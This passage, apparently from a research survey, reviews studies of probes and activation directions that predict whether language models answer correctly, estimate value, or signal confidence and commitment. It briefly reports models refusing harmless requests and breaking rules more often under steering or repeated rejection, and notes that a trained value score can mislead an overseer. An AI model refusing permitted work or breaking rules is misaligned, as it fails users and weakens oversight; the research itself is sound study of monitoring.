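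In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took the activation at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. To get their direction, they subtracted the mean activation for questions the model went on to get wrong from the mean for questions it went on to answer correctly. A high score along this direction therefore predicts a correct answer.

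Other studies read the activation later. A probe applied during the model's reasoning can also detect how well the reasoning is going, and one applied after the answer can also detect signs of a mistake already made. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that Orgad and colleagues (2025) found the signal to be strongest at the exact tokens of the answer, such as a name or number.

Checking an answer the model has already given can easily be mistaken for predicting whether its answer will be right. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a small model that runs the same layers several times for each token. An early version of the experiment used activations from just before the line giving the final answer to a logic puzzle, and Kirin described this as prediction. A later audit found that 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by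 that point.

Some papers attach a right or wrong answer from the dataset to each question, instead of using the model's own answer, and read the activation at the attached answer's last token. This is convenient because every question provides both a positive and a negative case. But the resulting probe is close to a truth probe, and it may not work on answers the model writes itself.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, fitted a direction on supplied answers to school science questions, then used it to choose among five answers the model had written to each trivia question. The chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, slightly less often than the model's default answer (36.0%). Perfect choices would have reached 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the change in format, since the supplied answers were short phrases and the model often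 wrote whole sentences. The subject matter changed too, so we can't tell from this experiment which change was responsible.

How well a direction identifies right answers also depends on what they are compared with. Armstrong and colleagues first subtracted the activation for a question with no answer from the activation for the same question with the right answer. The resulting direction was very consistent across questions, but it mostly reflected the presence of an answer. Using it to choose among four options in Gemma-2-2B gave the right answer only 27.6% of the time. Subtracting the activations for wrong answers instead raised accuracy to 66.5%.

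### Transfer between factual tests

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted their direction on TriviaQA, a large dataset of general-knowledge quiz questions, and tested it on five other datasets without refitting. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they used the same quiz results to train a classifier whose only input was the text of each question, encoded by a separate model. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

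| Test set | Correctness direction | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used for fitting) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text classifier beat the direction on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but did much worse than the direction on most of the new datasets. This is good evidence that the direction captures something that transfers better than the topics and wording of quiz questions.

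Because the direction failed on GSM8K, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness have separate directions. But the same direction did well on sums such as 5 plus 2, so arithmetic alone can't be the obstacle. The number of steps seems a more likely cause. At the end of a word problem, the model has not yet done any of the working, so a feature that tracks whether it can recall a fact would be of little use. Adding more quiz questions to the training data did not help. Directions fitted on GSM8K itself did reasonably well there, so the activations contain some signal, though it could simply be the length of the problem.

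The direction seems to follow how familiar the subject is, which is closer to confidence than to correctness. Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for a specific answer, and those questions scored lowest on the direction, below the ones the models tried and got wrong. The fitting counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, which explains why these questions scored low but not why they scored below other wrong answers. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B got right, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. One of its highest-scoring mistakes was about A. A. Milne, whose birth it dated ten years too late.

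Armstrong and colleagues found a similar boundary when the answers were supplied. They fit their direction using only fifty science questions from the ARC-Challenge test, then used it to choose among the options in other multiple-choice tests. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the option whose words the model assigned the highest probability.

| Test | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
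|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

The science direction helped with history, which suggests that it isn't specific to science. It hurt performance on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most natural continuation of a passage. This is only weak evidence of limited transfer, because a direction fitted on HellaSwag itself also hurt two of the three models. TruthfulQA provides clearer evidence, because a direction fitted on it gained between 38 and 45 points, several times as much as the science direction.

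The gains are measured against a weak baseline, which chooses the answer whose wording the model rates as most probable. This baseline scored only 35% to 48% on the science test, where guessing would get about 25%. Models normally answer such questions by naming a letter, which may well be more accurate and would then leave a smaller gain. The pattern of transfer across tasks is still informative, but these results don't show that the models hold a lot of knowledge that their answers don't reflect.

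### Evidence that each task has its own direction

Orgad and colleagues had already found that probes transfer between tasks that need similar skills but not between others, and concluded that models have several notions of truthfulness. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, also examined the directions themselves. They trained probes on a model's own answers to seven question sets, using the activation at the end of each answer. Probes trained on any of three factual sets, including TriviaQA, worked on the other two. Probes for biology and for two kinds of maths problem did not transfer well.

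Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues call near-orthogonal. That term is generous, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional space of their main model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Directions with a cosine near 0.5 may well have something in common. The cosine explained only 35% of the variation in how much accuracy the probes lost on a new task. Ying and colleagues also showed that the ordinary cosine is a poor guide to transfer for truth probes.

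Their second argument uses sparse probes, which are trained to use as few coordinates of the activation as possible. Probes for different tasks used almost entirely different coordinates, with an overlap below 15% for most pairs. This is weaker evidence against a shared feature than it looks. Many coordinates carry overlapping information and a sparse probe needs only some of them, so probes for two tasks could use different coordinates even if the tasks share a feature.

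In the mixture experiments, a probe trained on all seven datasets together did almost as well on each one as the probe trained on that dataset alone, and so did a probe made by adding up the seven separate directions. One direction can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones on every task, but it looks like a sum of dataset-specific directions that barely interfere with one another.

Azizian and colleagues also trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh, where accuracy dropped substantially. No weighted combination of the other six directions could match the seventh task's own probe. They take this as direct evidence that the directions are separate, but a shared direction would usually do worse than a task's own probe too, as in the earlier two-domain example. Accuracy would have to fall to chance to rule out a shared direction.

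Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, ran a similar test using supplied answers and 11 models, from GPT-2 to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, and got a more hopeful result. Within TruthfulQA, the probe was most accurate when it could use two to eight dimensions, and nearly as accurate with only one.

Probes fitted only on TruthfulQA transferred poorly. Their AUROC, averaged over three other sets (science questions, common-sense questions and claims to verify), ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 depending on the model. On a fourth set, HaluEval, which pairs questions and passages with answers, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.47. A probe fitted on HaluEval scored 0.99 there, and its direction was nearly at right angles to the one from TruthfulQA.

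Cho and colleagues describe this as a signal that is present but points in a different direction. But two unrelated directions would normally give scores near 0.5, so some feature associated with right answers in TruthfulQA must be associated with wrong ones in HaluEval. A score of 0.99 is also high enough to suspect that the wrong answers can be identified by some feature of their style or format.

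When Cho and colleagues trained probes on three datasets together and tested them on the one left out, the average score rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five models with at least a billion parameters. Mistral-7B went from 0.39 to 0.81. Qwen2-7B reached 0.91, about the same as a probe trained and tested on TruthfulQA. The GPT-2 models hardly improved, but they were both smaller and less trained to follow instructions, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

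This is the best evidence so far for a shared correctness direction, because the probe worked on a dataset it had not seen. It conflicts with Azizian and colleagues' findings, most likely because the two studies used different kinds of questions and answers. Cho and colleagues used short factual and common-sense questions with supplied answers, and left HaluEval out of these averages. Azizian and colleagues included maths, biology and reading passages, and used answers the model had written. A shared direction for recalling and recognising facts would fit both sets of results, but one that also covers mathematical reasoning would not.

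Cho and colleagues also steered six models with the direction they fitted on TruthfulQA, but tested steering only on that dataset. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 56% without steering, 52% with the direction added and 61% with it subtracted, so steering harmed the model slightly more than it helped. Random directions changed the error rate by less than a percentage point, which suggests the effect is specific to this direction. When they removed the direction, probes fell to chance, but they didn't measure how removal affected the model's answers, so this doesn't show that the model relies on the direction.

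### What cheaper signals already predict

A probe can score well just by detecting hard questions. That would be some use to an overseer, but it wouldn't show whether the particular answer is right, and the question text alone provides the same information. The classifier that beat the correctness direction on TriviaQA made its predictions from the question text.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) made this comparison stricter by giving the rival classifiers the question's words, its length, any year it mentioned, its subject and a label for its intended difficulty. On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe applied before the model answered beat the best of these classifiers by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise.

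The results for Llama 3.2 3B were very different. On TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions, its probe beat the best rival by 21 to 25 points. When moved between question sets, the probe kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while the Qwen and Gemma probes transferred very poorly. Kazei suggests the difference comes from a stage in Llama's post-training that taught the model to decline questions it tended to get confidently wrong. Model size does not explain it, since a larger Qwen model gained little. If Kazei is right, training can help create a general correctness signal, but this remains a guess because the comparison included only one model trained this way.

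Kirin found that puzzle difficulty accounted for much of a probe's apparently strong result. On an initial set of logic puzzles, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probability the model gave to those tokens. Kirin then generated 1,164 new puzzles and gave the baseline classifier simple facts about each, such as the number of steps in the proof. The baseline scored 0.681 and the probe scored 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the uncertainty range for that gain just included zero.

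The model's output probabilities can also predict correctness about as well as an internal measure, except where the model is confidently mistaken. One method is to ask the model whether an answer is true and take the probability it gives to "True". For Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 for this method on three ordinary test sets, about the same as their internal measure. On TruthfulQA, the method's AUROC fell to 0.48, while the internal measure's stayed at 0.93. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to elicit popular misconceptions, so a model's confidence there often reflects how common a belief is.

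Two other papers measure how much activations add beyond the model's outputs, and the gain is usually small. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) attributes most "hidden knowledge" to badly calibrated output probabilities, which can be corrected without activations. The remaining gain from activations was 0.008 to 0.076 AUROC. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to a set of output signals raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. On a second task, which depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, the gain was at most 0.004, but the output signals were already close to perfect.

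Features of the answer itself, such as its length, can also help predict whether it is right. On GSM8K, Kirin got an AUROC of 0.687 from answer length alone and 0.731 from length and token probabilities together. The activations gave 0.745, and everything combined gave 0.797. However, length may be less informative than these results suggest, because answers cut off at the token limit counted as wrong. When Kirin repeated the procedure on other problems, 61% of answers were correct with the original limit of 224 tokens. With twice the limit, 94% of the answers that the grading program could read were correct.

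Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared predictions from hidden states with predictions from the text on long solutions to hard maths problems. Their probe was a small transformer, more powerful than a linear probe, and had an AUROC of 0.81 on both a 4-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77. Adding the probe's score to those features improved the prediction, so the probe captured some information that the features missed.

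### Telling apart two answers to the same question

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation. Researchers often do this with computer code, because they can run the same tests on several attempts at one task.

In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) tested whether a direction could pick the one working program out of four. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On BigCodeBench, a set of realistic programming tasks, directions fitted on other tasks from the same benchmark chose correctly 50% to 56% of the time. Random choice scored 27.5%, and choosing by the models' own confidence ratings scored at most 41%. Directions evidently transferred poorly from other sets of programming tasks. Those fitted on a simpler benchmark chose correctly 26% to 48% of the time,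 and those fitted on tasks invented by a language model 12% to 33%.

In these comparisons, the working program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while the three faulty ones came from other language models. The program to which the model assigned the highest probability was the working one only about 5% of the time, far below chance, apparently because the models assigned higher probability to machine-written code. A direction fitted on such pairs might therefore partly detect who wrote the program.

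Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this in a second experiment, where each model ranked ten of its own attempts. For Mistral on HumanEval, an easier benchmark, the top-ranked program passed the tests on 41.3% of tasks, compared with 38.0% for a random pick. The advantage was much smaller than in the first experiment.

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha et al., 2026) controlled for style more directly by making tiny changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", so that working and broken versions looked almost identical. It tested DiffuCoder, a model that fills in masked code over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. A direction in the model still separated working from broken programs with an AUROC of about 0.68, which is evidence that the direction is linked to correctness and not only to style.

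But the direction predicted correctness no better than the model's own confidence did. Among attempts at the same problem, Miglani and colleagues report scores of 0.842 for the probe and 0.838 for confidence in DiffuCoder. In Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model, the probe scored 0.677 and confidence scored 0.703. The DiffuCoder comparison covered only 19 problems, and choosing the best layer on the test data favoured the probe.

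In Kirin's second set of logic puzzles, the activations did contain more than confidence and difficulty. Using only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, the probe scored a right answer above a wrong answer to the same puzzle in 74% of 73 pairs. Token probabilities and facts about the puzzle together identified the right answer 52% of the time, no better than chance. But the same information was visible in the text, since a simple classifier based on which words appeared in those tokens was right 75% of the time.

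The probe may have detected how early an answer stated its conclusion, rather than whether it was right. In most pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. Across all 237 pairs, the probe chose correctly 76% of the time when the wrong answer stated its conclusion first, and 52% when it did not. On GSM8K, where right and wrong answers hardly differed in timing, the probe chose correctly in only 53% of pairs.

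## Signals that the current attempt is going well

Before a model finishes a long task, its activations may already contain an estimate of whether its current approach will work. Researchers have found directions that behave like such an estimate in maths, code and simple games. Steering along these directions changes how confident the model says it is and how readily it starts over. There is less evidence that they track actual success, and some also respond to things that have little to do with it.

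### The value of an unfinished attempt

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good outcomes. In that field, the value of a state is the reward the system can expect from that point onward if it goes on behaving as it does. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) defines its value as

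V(s_t) = E[ R | s_t ],

where s_t is the state after t tokens and R is the reward for the finished response. If R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value is the probability that the model will end up with the right answer. Researchers can estimate it by having the model continue from the same point many times. If seven of ten continuations succeed, the value is about 0.7. Subhnil and colleagues trained some of their probes on these success rates.

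Value can differ from the correctness of the text so far. A solution with a mistake in its third line still has a high value if the model usually corrects such mistakes. The value is low when every step so far is correct but the method is unlikely to produce the answer.

A simple formula can recover much of this quantity. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates value for Qwen3-4B with a linear combination of the model's activations and measures of its uncertainty about the next token. The estimates had a correlation of 0.834 with the target, and none of the neural networks tried in place of the linear combination had a higher correlation. As with the probes for answer correctness, some of this success may come from recognising hard questions.

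In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for the individual coordinates that carry the signal. They trained a small network to predict value from activations, then discarded the inputs with the smallest weights. Fewer than 1% of the coordinates predicted success about as well as all of them. These predictions, made before the model wrote anything, were only moderately accurate. The coordinates selected on two maths datasets and one science dataset overlapped more than expected by chance.

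Setting the top 1% of these "value neurons" to zero in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model cut accuracy on a set of competition maths problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random coordinates changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. In the one layer where Xu and colleagues compared tasks, zeroing the value neurons cut accuracy by 16 to 40 points on three reasoning tests and changed it by less than four points on two tests of factual recall.

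This may be evidence that the model needs its value signal to reason, but Xu and colleagues call it preliminary, partly because the chosen coordinates may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Disturbing such coordinates could disrupt a long calculation but leave a one-line factual answer intact, so the overlap could also explain the contrast between reasoning and recall.

### Checking intermediate answers

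Reasoning models write out long working before their final answer, and they often reach an intermediate answer and then try another route. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used these intermediate answers to test whether activations show how an attempt is going. They split the working at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" and had another language model judge whether the answer in each passage was correct. They then trained a probe to predict whether the answer was correct from the activation at the passage's last token. The probe could be a small neural network, but a linear one often worked just as well.

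The table gives AUROCs for an 8-billion-parameter model. MATH and AIME contain competition problems, and AIME is the harder of the two. KnowLogic contains multiple-choice logic puzzles.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the probes transfer between maths datasets but not reliably between maths and logic, though their results can be read more hopefully. The logic probe did well on all three maths sets, and on AIME it matched the probe trained on AIME, which scored 0.80. The maths probes did poorly on logic, but the logic probe scored only 0.67 there, so there was not much signal to find. Transfer did worsen calibration, the match between a probe's predicted probabilities and the actual share of right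 answers. On AIME, the probabilities from all three transferred probes were off by 25 to 31 percentage points on average.

These scores are much better than those of the quiz-trained directions in the previous section, which were barely above chance on GSM8K. But Zhang and colleagues had an easier task, because they read the activation after the model had worked through the problem and stated an answer.

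They also tried the probe earlier in the passage. A tenth of the way through, its accuracy on MATH was 14 percentage points below its peak of 79%, and it improved mostly near the end. These accuracies are hard to interpret because about 77% of the intermediate answers were right. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) objects more generally that most studies of this kind, including those that probe at intermediate answers, do not control for problem difficulty.

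When Zhang and colleagues stopped the model at the first intermediate answer that their probe rated at least 85% likely to be right, the model wrote about 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy barely changed (88.2% compared with 88.6%). At a different level of savings, similar for both methods, stopping with the probe gave 87.4% accuracy and stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5%. They take this as a sign that the model has information about correctness that it fails to use. The experiment does not quite show this, because a probe that only recognised easy problems would also save tokens by stopping early on them.

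A probe on an ordinary chat model built from the same base did much worse, which may mean that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. There is also evidence that reasoning models use some internal check. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on CountDown, a number game. Disabling as few as three attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, stopped the model from verifying its answers.

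### The value axis

All the probes described so far learned from marked answers to maths, science or logic questions. Jiang and colleagues wanted a direction for success at any goal, so they built theirs from the earlier guessing game, in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule.

After each attempt, the user replies "+1" or "−1", and the player has up to five attempts before the next paragraph. Between the second and sixth paragraphs, the player works out the rule and from then on satisfies it on the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, wrote 300 such games in the style of Qwen3-8B, the model under study. Scripting the games let the researchers decide when the player discovered the rule.

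They then took the first paragraph the player wrote after discovering the rule and split it at the token that satisfies the rule. In one example, the rule calls for a dash, and the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The value axis contrasts the words after that token with the words before it, averaged over all the games. The idea is that the player knows the rule throughout the sentence but has secured the reward only after the token.

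At layers 21 and 22, this direction separated the words before the key token from those after it with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 rules that weren't used to build it. A direction that tracked position in the text might also pass this test, so the stronger evidence comes from other tasks.

Jiang and colleagues had the model solve 455 AIME problems and then asked it, "Do you think your answer is correct?" The score just before the reply separated cases where the model usually said yes from those where it usually said no, with an AUROC above 0.75. The score also tended to be lower in solutions containing phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually", and it dropped sharply just before the model changed course. Because these tests compare the axis with the model's stated opinion and behaviour, not with the answer key, they are stronger evidence of a link with confidence, which a later section covers, than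 of a link with actual success.

For the coding test, Jiang and colleagues took working solutions to 225 programming problems and altered each in several ways. The working version had a higher average score than every kind of altered version. Shuffling the lines produced the largest gap (1.05 standard deviations), followed by replacing variable names with single letters (0.69). Logical bugs and syntax errors made less difference. This fits poorly with a measure of expected success, because a program still works after its variables are renamed but not when it has a bug. The axis seems to respond at least as much to how orderly the code looks as to whether it works.

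#### Steering along it

Adding the direction while the model worked on AIME problems made it backtrack less often, and subtracting it made it backtrack more. When asked whether an unfinished solution would reach the correct answer, the model answered yes more often with the direction added and less often with it subtracted.

A direction that made the word "yes" more likely would have the same effect, so Jiang and colleagues also asked the model whether the answer would be incorrect. Adding the direction then made "yes" less frequent, which rules out a general increase in agreement and makes an effect on confidence the most natural explanation.

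In programming, adding the direction produced shorter solutions with fewer comments and type hints (notes about what kind of data a variable holds). Subtracting it produced long, rambling comments. A single direction from a word game therefore changed behaviour in both maths and code, which partly meets the test of use. But these measurements are of behaviour, and a model that doubts itself less may leave more of its mistakes uncorrected.

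#### Training the model to prefer a word

Jiang and colleagues next asked whether training could change what the axis responds to. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. They trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a short list. After training, the copies chose their word 88% of the time, up from 27%.

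Before training, the favoured word had the highest value score on its list in 21% of trials, which is about chance. After training, it did in 36.2% of trials, and the rate rose in 44 of the 50 copies. Nothing in the training mentioned the value axis. The effect is partial, since the copies nearly always chose the favoured word but it usually did not score highest.

It did reach unrelated work. When told to use the favoured word in naming their variables, the copies wrote shorter programs with fewer comments and type hints, much as if someone had steered them towards high value. Other words had no such effect, and copies trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they had to use it. The extra confidence was not always deserved. In one printed example, the copy that used its favoured word, "keyboard", confidently gave a one-line formula that is wrong. (The longer solution with a neutral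 word is wrong too.)

A model can have a high value score because its text contains something that training rewarded, regardless of how likely it is to succeed at the task. An overseer who read the score as a forecast of success would be misled in such cases.

#### A second direction from the same games

Jiang and colleagues derived another direction, the boundary axis, from the same conversations by subtracting activations in the paragraph before the first "+1" from those in the paragraph after it. After preference training, the favoured word's score on the boundary axis rose even where the word appeared only in the user's list. On the value axis, the share of top rankings for the word rose from 24.1% to 35.9% in the model's own reply but barely changed in the user's list, from 19.3% to 20.2%.

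The two axes differed similarly under steering. Adding the boundary axis to a word in the user's list made the untrained model choose it more often (44.1%, up from 37.7%), but adding the value axis did not. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the boundary axis encodes how good something is, meaning how likely it is to win approval, while the value axis encodes how confident the model is in what it is doing. If they are right, even a simple game with a single reward engages at least two distinguishable signals. The comparison covers only ten words. It also illustrates a limitation they acknowledge, which is that there are many reasonable ways to build a value axis and theirs may include quirks of this game.

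Nearly all of this work concerns one model with 8 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues also built an axis for a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, where it also worked on new rules, but they used it for only one further experiment. They did not establish whether the axis comes from pretraining or post-training. Some of the scores clearly depend on post-training, since the chat model's scores were low for politically sensitive questions and high for requests to extract facts from a text, and the base model did not show this pattern.

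### The functional welfare axis

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, also found a similar direction, in their case by training models with rewards. They placed models in a text maze whose tiles were emoji chosen to carry no emotional associations (a card index, a set square and a receipt). Moving onto one emoji earned a reward, another brought a punishment, and the third was an ordinary path. After training, the researchers took the average activation for moves that led to reward and subtracted the average for the other two outcomes to get a reward direction. They computed a punishment direction the same way.

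The reward and punishment directions pointed almost opposite ways. With only two outcomes this would be true by construction, which is why the experiment included the path as a third. Even with three, if the average activations were all equally far apart, the cosine between the two directions would already be −0.5. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the original result as −0.947 at the layer where the opposition was strongest, and −0.21 on average over all layers. So the opposition is much stronger than the −0.5 baseline, but only in some layers.

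Steering with the punishment direction made models report feeling bad, express self-doubt, backtrack excessively and refuse harmless requests. Steering with the reward direction had the opposite effects. The effects persisted when Han and colleagues swapped which emoji earned the reward, and when they changed the model family or the training algorithm. They also appeared when the researchers added the directions to models that had never been trained on the maze, including models with no post-training. Han and colleagues therefore argue that reinforcement learning makes use of a direction that already exists. They call it a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how things are going for the system relative to its goals, and do not claim that the system experiences anything.

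According to Han's summary of *How's it going?*, right answers to maths and general-knowledge exam questions also scored higher on the reward direction than wrong ones. This held within groups of questions on which the model was about equally confident. This is better evidence than the AIME tests gave for the value axis, because it uses actual correctness and at least partly separates correctness from confidence.

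Jiang and colleagues consider the two axes related. Steering along either one affects backtracking and confidence, but similar effects do not show that the axes are the same direction. The studies also built them from different tasks.

Replications so far are mixed. *functional wellbeing*, a set of in-progress results on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports a late-layer cosine of −0.86 for Qwen3-14B, −0.54 for Qwen3-4B and +0.09 for a Llama model that did not master the maze. Li and colleagues also used Qwen3-4B and got −0.948 with the training settings in the released code and −0.694 with those in the paper's appendix. How strongly the two directions oppose each other appears to depend a good deal on how well the training goes.

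Most of the evidence that such states matter also comes from steering. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten studies, including their own, and concluded that naturally arising states are weaker and less consistent than induced ones. They did find one effect without steering: repeatedly rejecting Gemma 3 27B's answers made it express more frustration and break rules more often.

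### Separating an outcome from how the model learned of it

If a direction represents how well things have turned out, its score should not depend on whether the model expected the outcome. Li and colleagues tested this in a maze they designed. The model makes fifteen moves, and at a fixed point an unavoidable wind carries it onto a tile worth +15 or −15 points. In half of the runs, a message three steps earlier tells the model which tile it will be. Each of these runs is paired with one that has the same maze and wind but no message. Afterwards, the model gets a receipt showing the change in points, either as a number or as a sentence.

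Changing the wording of the receipt had little effect on how well a direction fitted by difference of means separated good from bad outcomes. In Qwen3-4B, a direction fitted on numbers had an AUROC of 0.670 on numbers and 0.648 on sentences, so it kept 87% of its advantage over chance (0.5). Changing the history had a much larger effect. A direction fitted on announced runs scored 0.830 on announced runs and 0.580 on unannounced ones, keeping only 24% of its advantage, even though the model had just read the same receipt in both.

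That comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because outcomes are harder to read from unannounced runs with any direction. Even a direction fitted on unannounced runs scored only 0.670 on them. Relative to that score, the announced direction kept about half of the available signal, and the proportion is similar in Qwen3-8B and GPT-oss-20B. In Gemma-3-4B it lost nothing, though the signal there was already weak. History clearly affects the reading in three of the four models, but there is also a shared component.

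Li and colleagues also compared adding the direction with removing it. In Qwen3-4B, they added a shift along the direction as large as the one a real announcement of bad news causes. This changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while random directions of the same size changed at most 1%, so the direction steers the model by the usual standard. However, a real announcement of bad news changed about 41% of moves. When they removed the direction, runs with good and bad announcements still differed in 30.3% of moves, compared with 31.3% before. The model's response to the announcement evidently depends mostly on something other than this direction. They removed it from only one layer, at the current token, so the information could also have survived elsewhere and returned later.

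In their last experiment, they gave Qwen3-4B the maze training that Han and colleagues had used. Value in the strict sense concerns future reward, so they measured how much the direction helped predict the reward still to come. Its share of what all the predictors together could explain rose from about 3% before training to 38% after. Removing the direction from three layers shrank the effect of the announcements by 2% before training and 19% after. The dependence on history weakened but did not disappear.

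Training with rewards turned a direction that the model hardly relied on into one that carries information about future reward and has some effect on the model's choices. This fits the claim that reinforcement learning recruits an existing direction, but also suggests that the direction was a poor estimate of value before training. Li and colleagues trained only one model with these settings and measured their own good-versus-bad direction, which may differ from the welfare axis.

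## Confidence and commitment compared with correctness

A probe that predicts right answers may be detecting the model's confidence. Confident answers are usually right, so a test set with few confident mistakes can't show which of the two the probe detects. In several 2026 studies of cases where confidence and correctness differ, activations generally predicted how the model would judge its own answer much better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Signals of confidence also carried over to new tasks more easily than signals of correctness.

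### Four quantities that can differ

Token probability is the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer as it writes them. Stated confidence is the number or phrase it gives when asked how sure it is. Commitment is whether the model keeps its answer when it could withdraw it, for instance by replying "I don't know". The probability that the answer is correct is separate from all three, and measuring it requires an answer key.

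In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. In another format, a right answer scored one point, a wrong answer lost two, and passing scored zero. At 90% confidence, answering scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points on average, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions they had rated at 90 or more. Ratings in different formats barely correlated, so even stated confidence is hardly a single quantity.

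*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which a model settles on an answer only because it has spent so long on the problem. The table also includes two cases from *Not One Belief*, which tested how models respond when a user continues the conversation.

| Case | Higher | Lower |
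|---|---|---|
| A model rates its confidence at 90 or more, then passes when a mistake would cost points (Ghosh and colleagues) | Stated confidence | Readiness to stand by the answer |
| A model stops checking and goes with an answer it still doubts (Cheng and colleagues) | Readiness to stand by the answer | Stated confidence |
| A user asks for the answer again, and accuracy hardly changes (*Not One Belief*) | Token probability, which rises | Stated confidence, which falls |
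| A model repeats a right answer, but abstains when a user offers that option (*Not One Belief*) | Probability of being right | Readiness to stand by the answer |

### Predicting whether a model will commit to its answer

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether a model's stated confidence more closely tracks the correctness of its answer or its decision to commit to that answer. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in a separate step. It was told only afterward that it could either commit to the answer, which would go to a fictitious user, or abstain. Across eight models, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 AUROC on average. Token probability predicted both about equally well.

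A model that abstained whenever its confidence fell below a cut-off would also show this gap, because its confidence would determine the decision but only partly predict correctness. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain. In the four models that answer without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence has a separate component tied to commitment. The test shows that something unrelated to correctness affects both stated confidence and the decision to abstain, but this could be random error in a single internal estimate that the model uses for both.

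Kumaran then trained two probes on Gemma 4 31B, one to predict whether the answer was right and the other to predict whether the model would commit to it. Both used the activation just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. The correctness probe improved slowly with depth and levelled off near 0.66 by layer 30, about the same as stated confidence and token probability combined. The decision probe improved sharply through the middle layers and reached 0.94 at layer 38.

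| Where the probes read Gemma 4 | Right or wrong (best AUROC) | Commit or abstain (best AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| First token after the answer | 0.66 | 0.94 |

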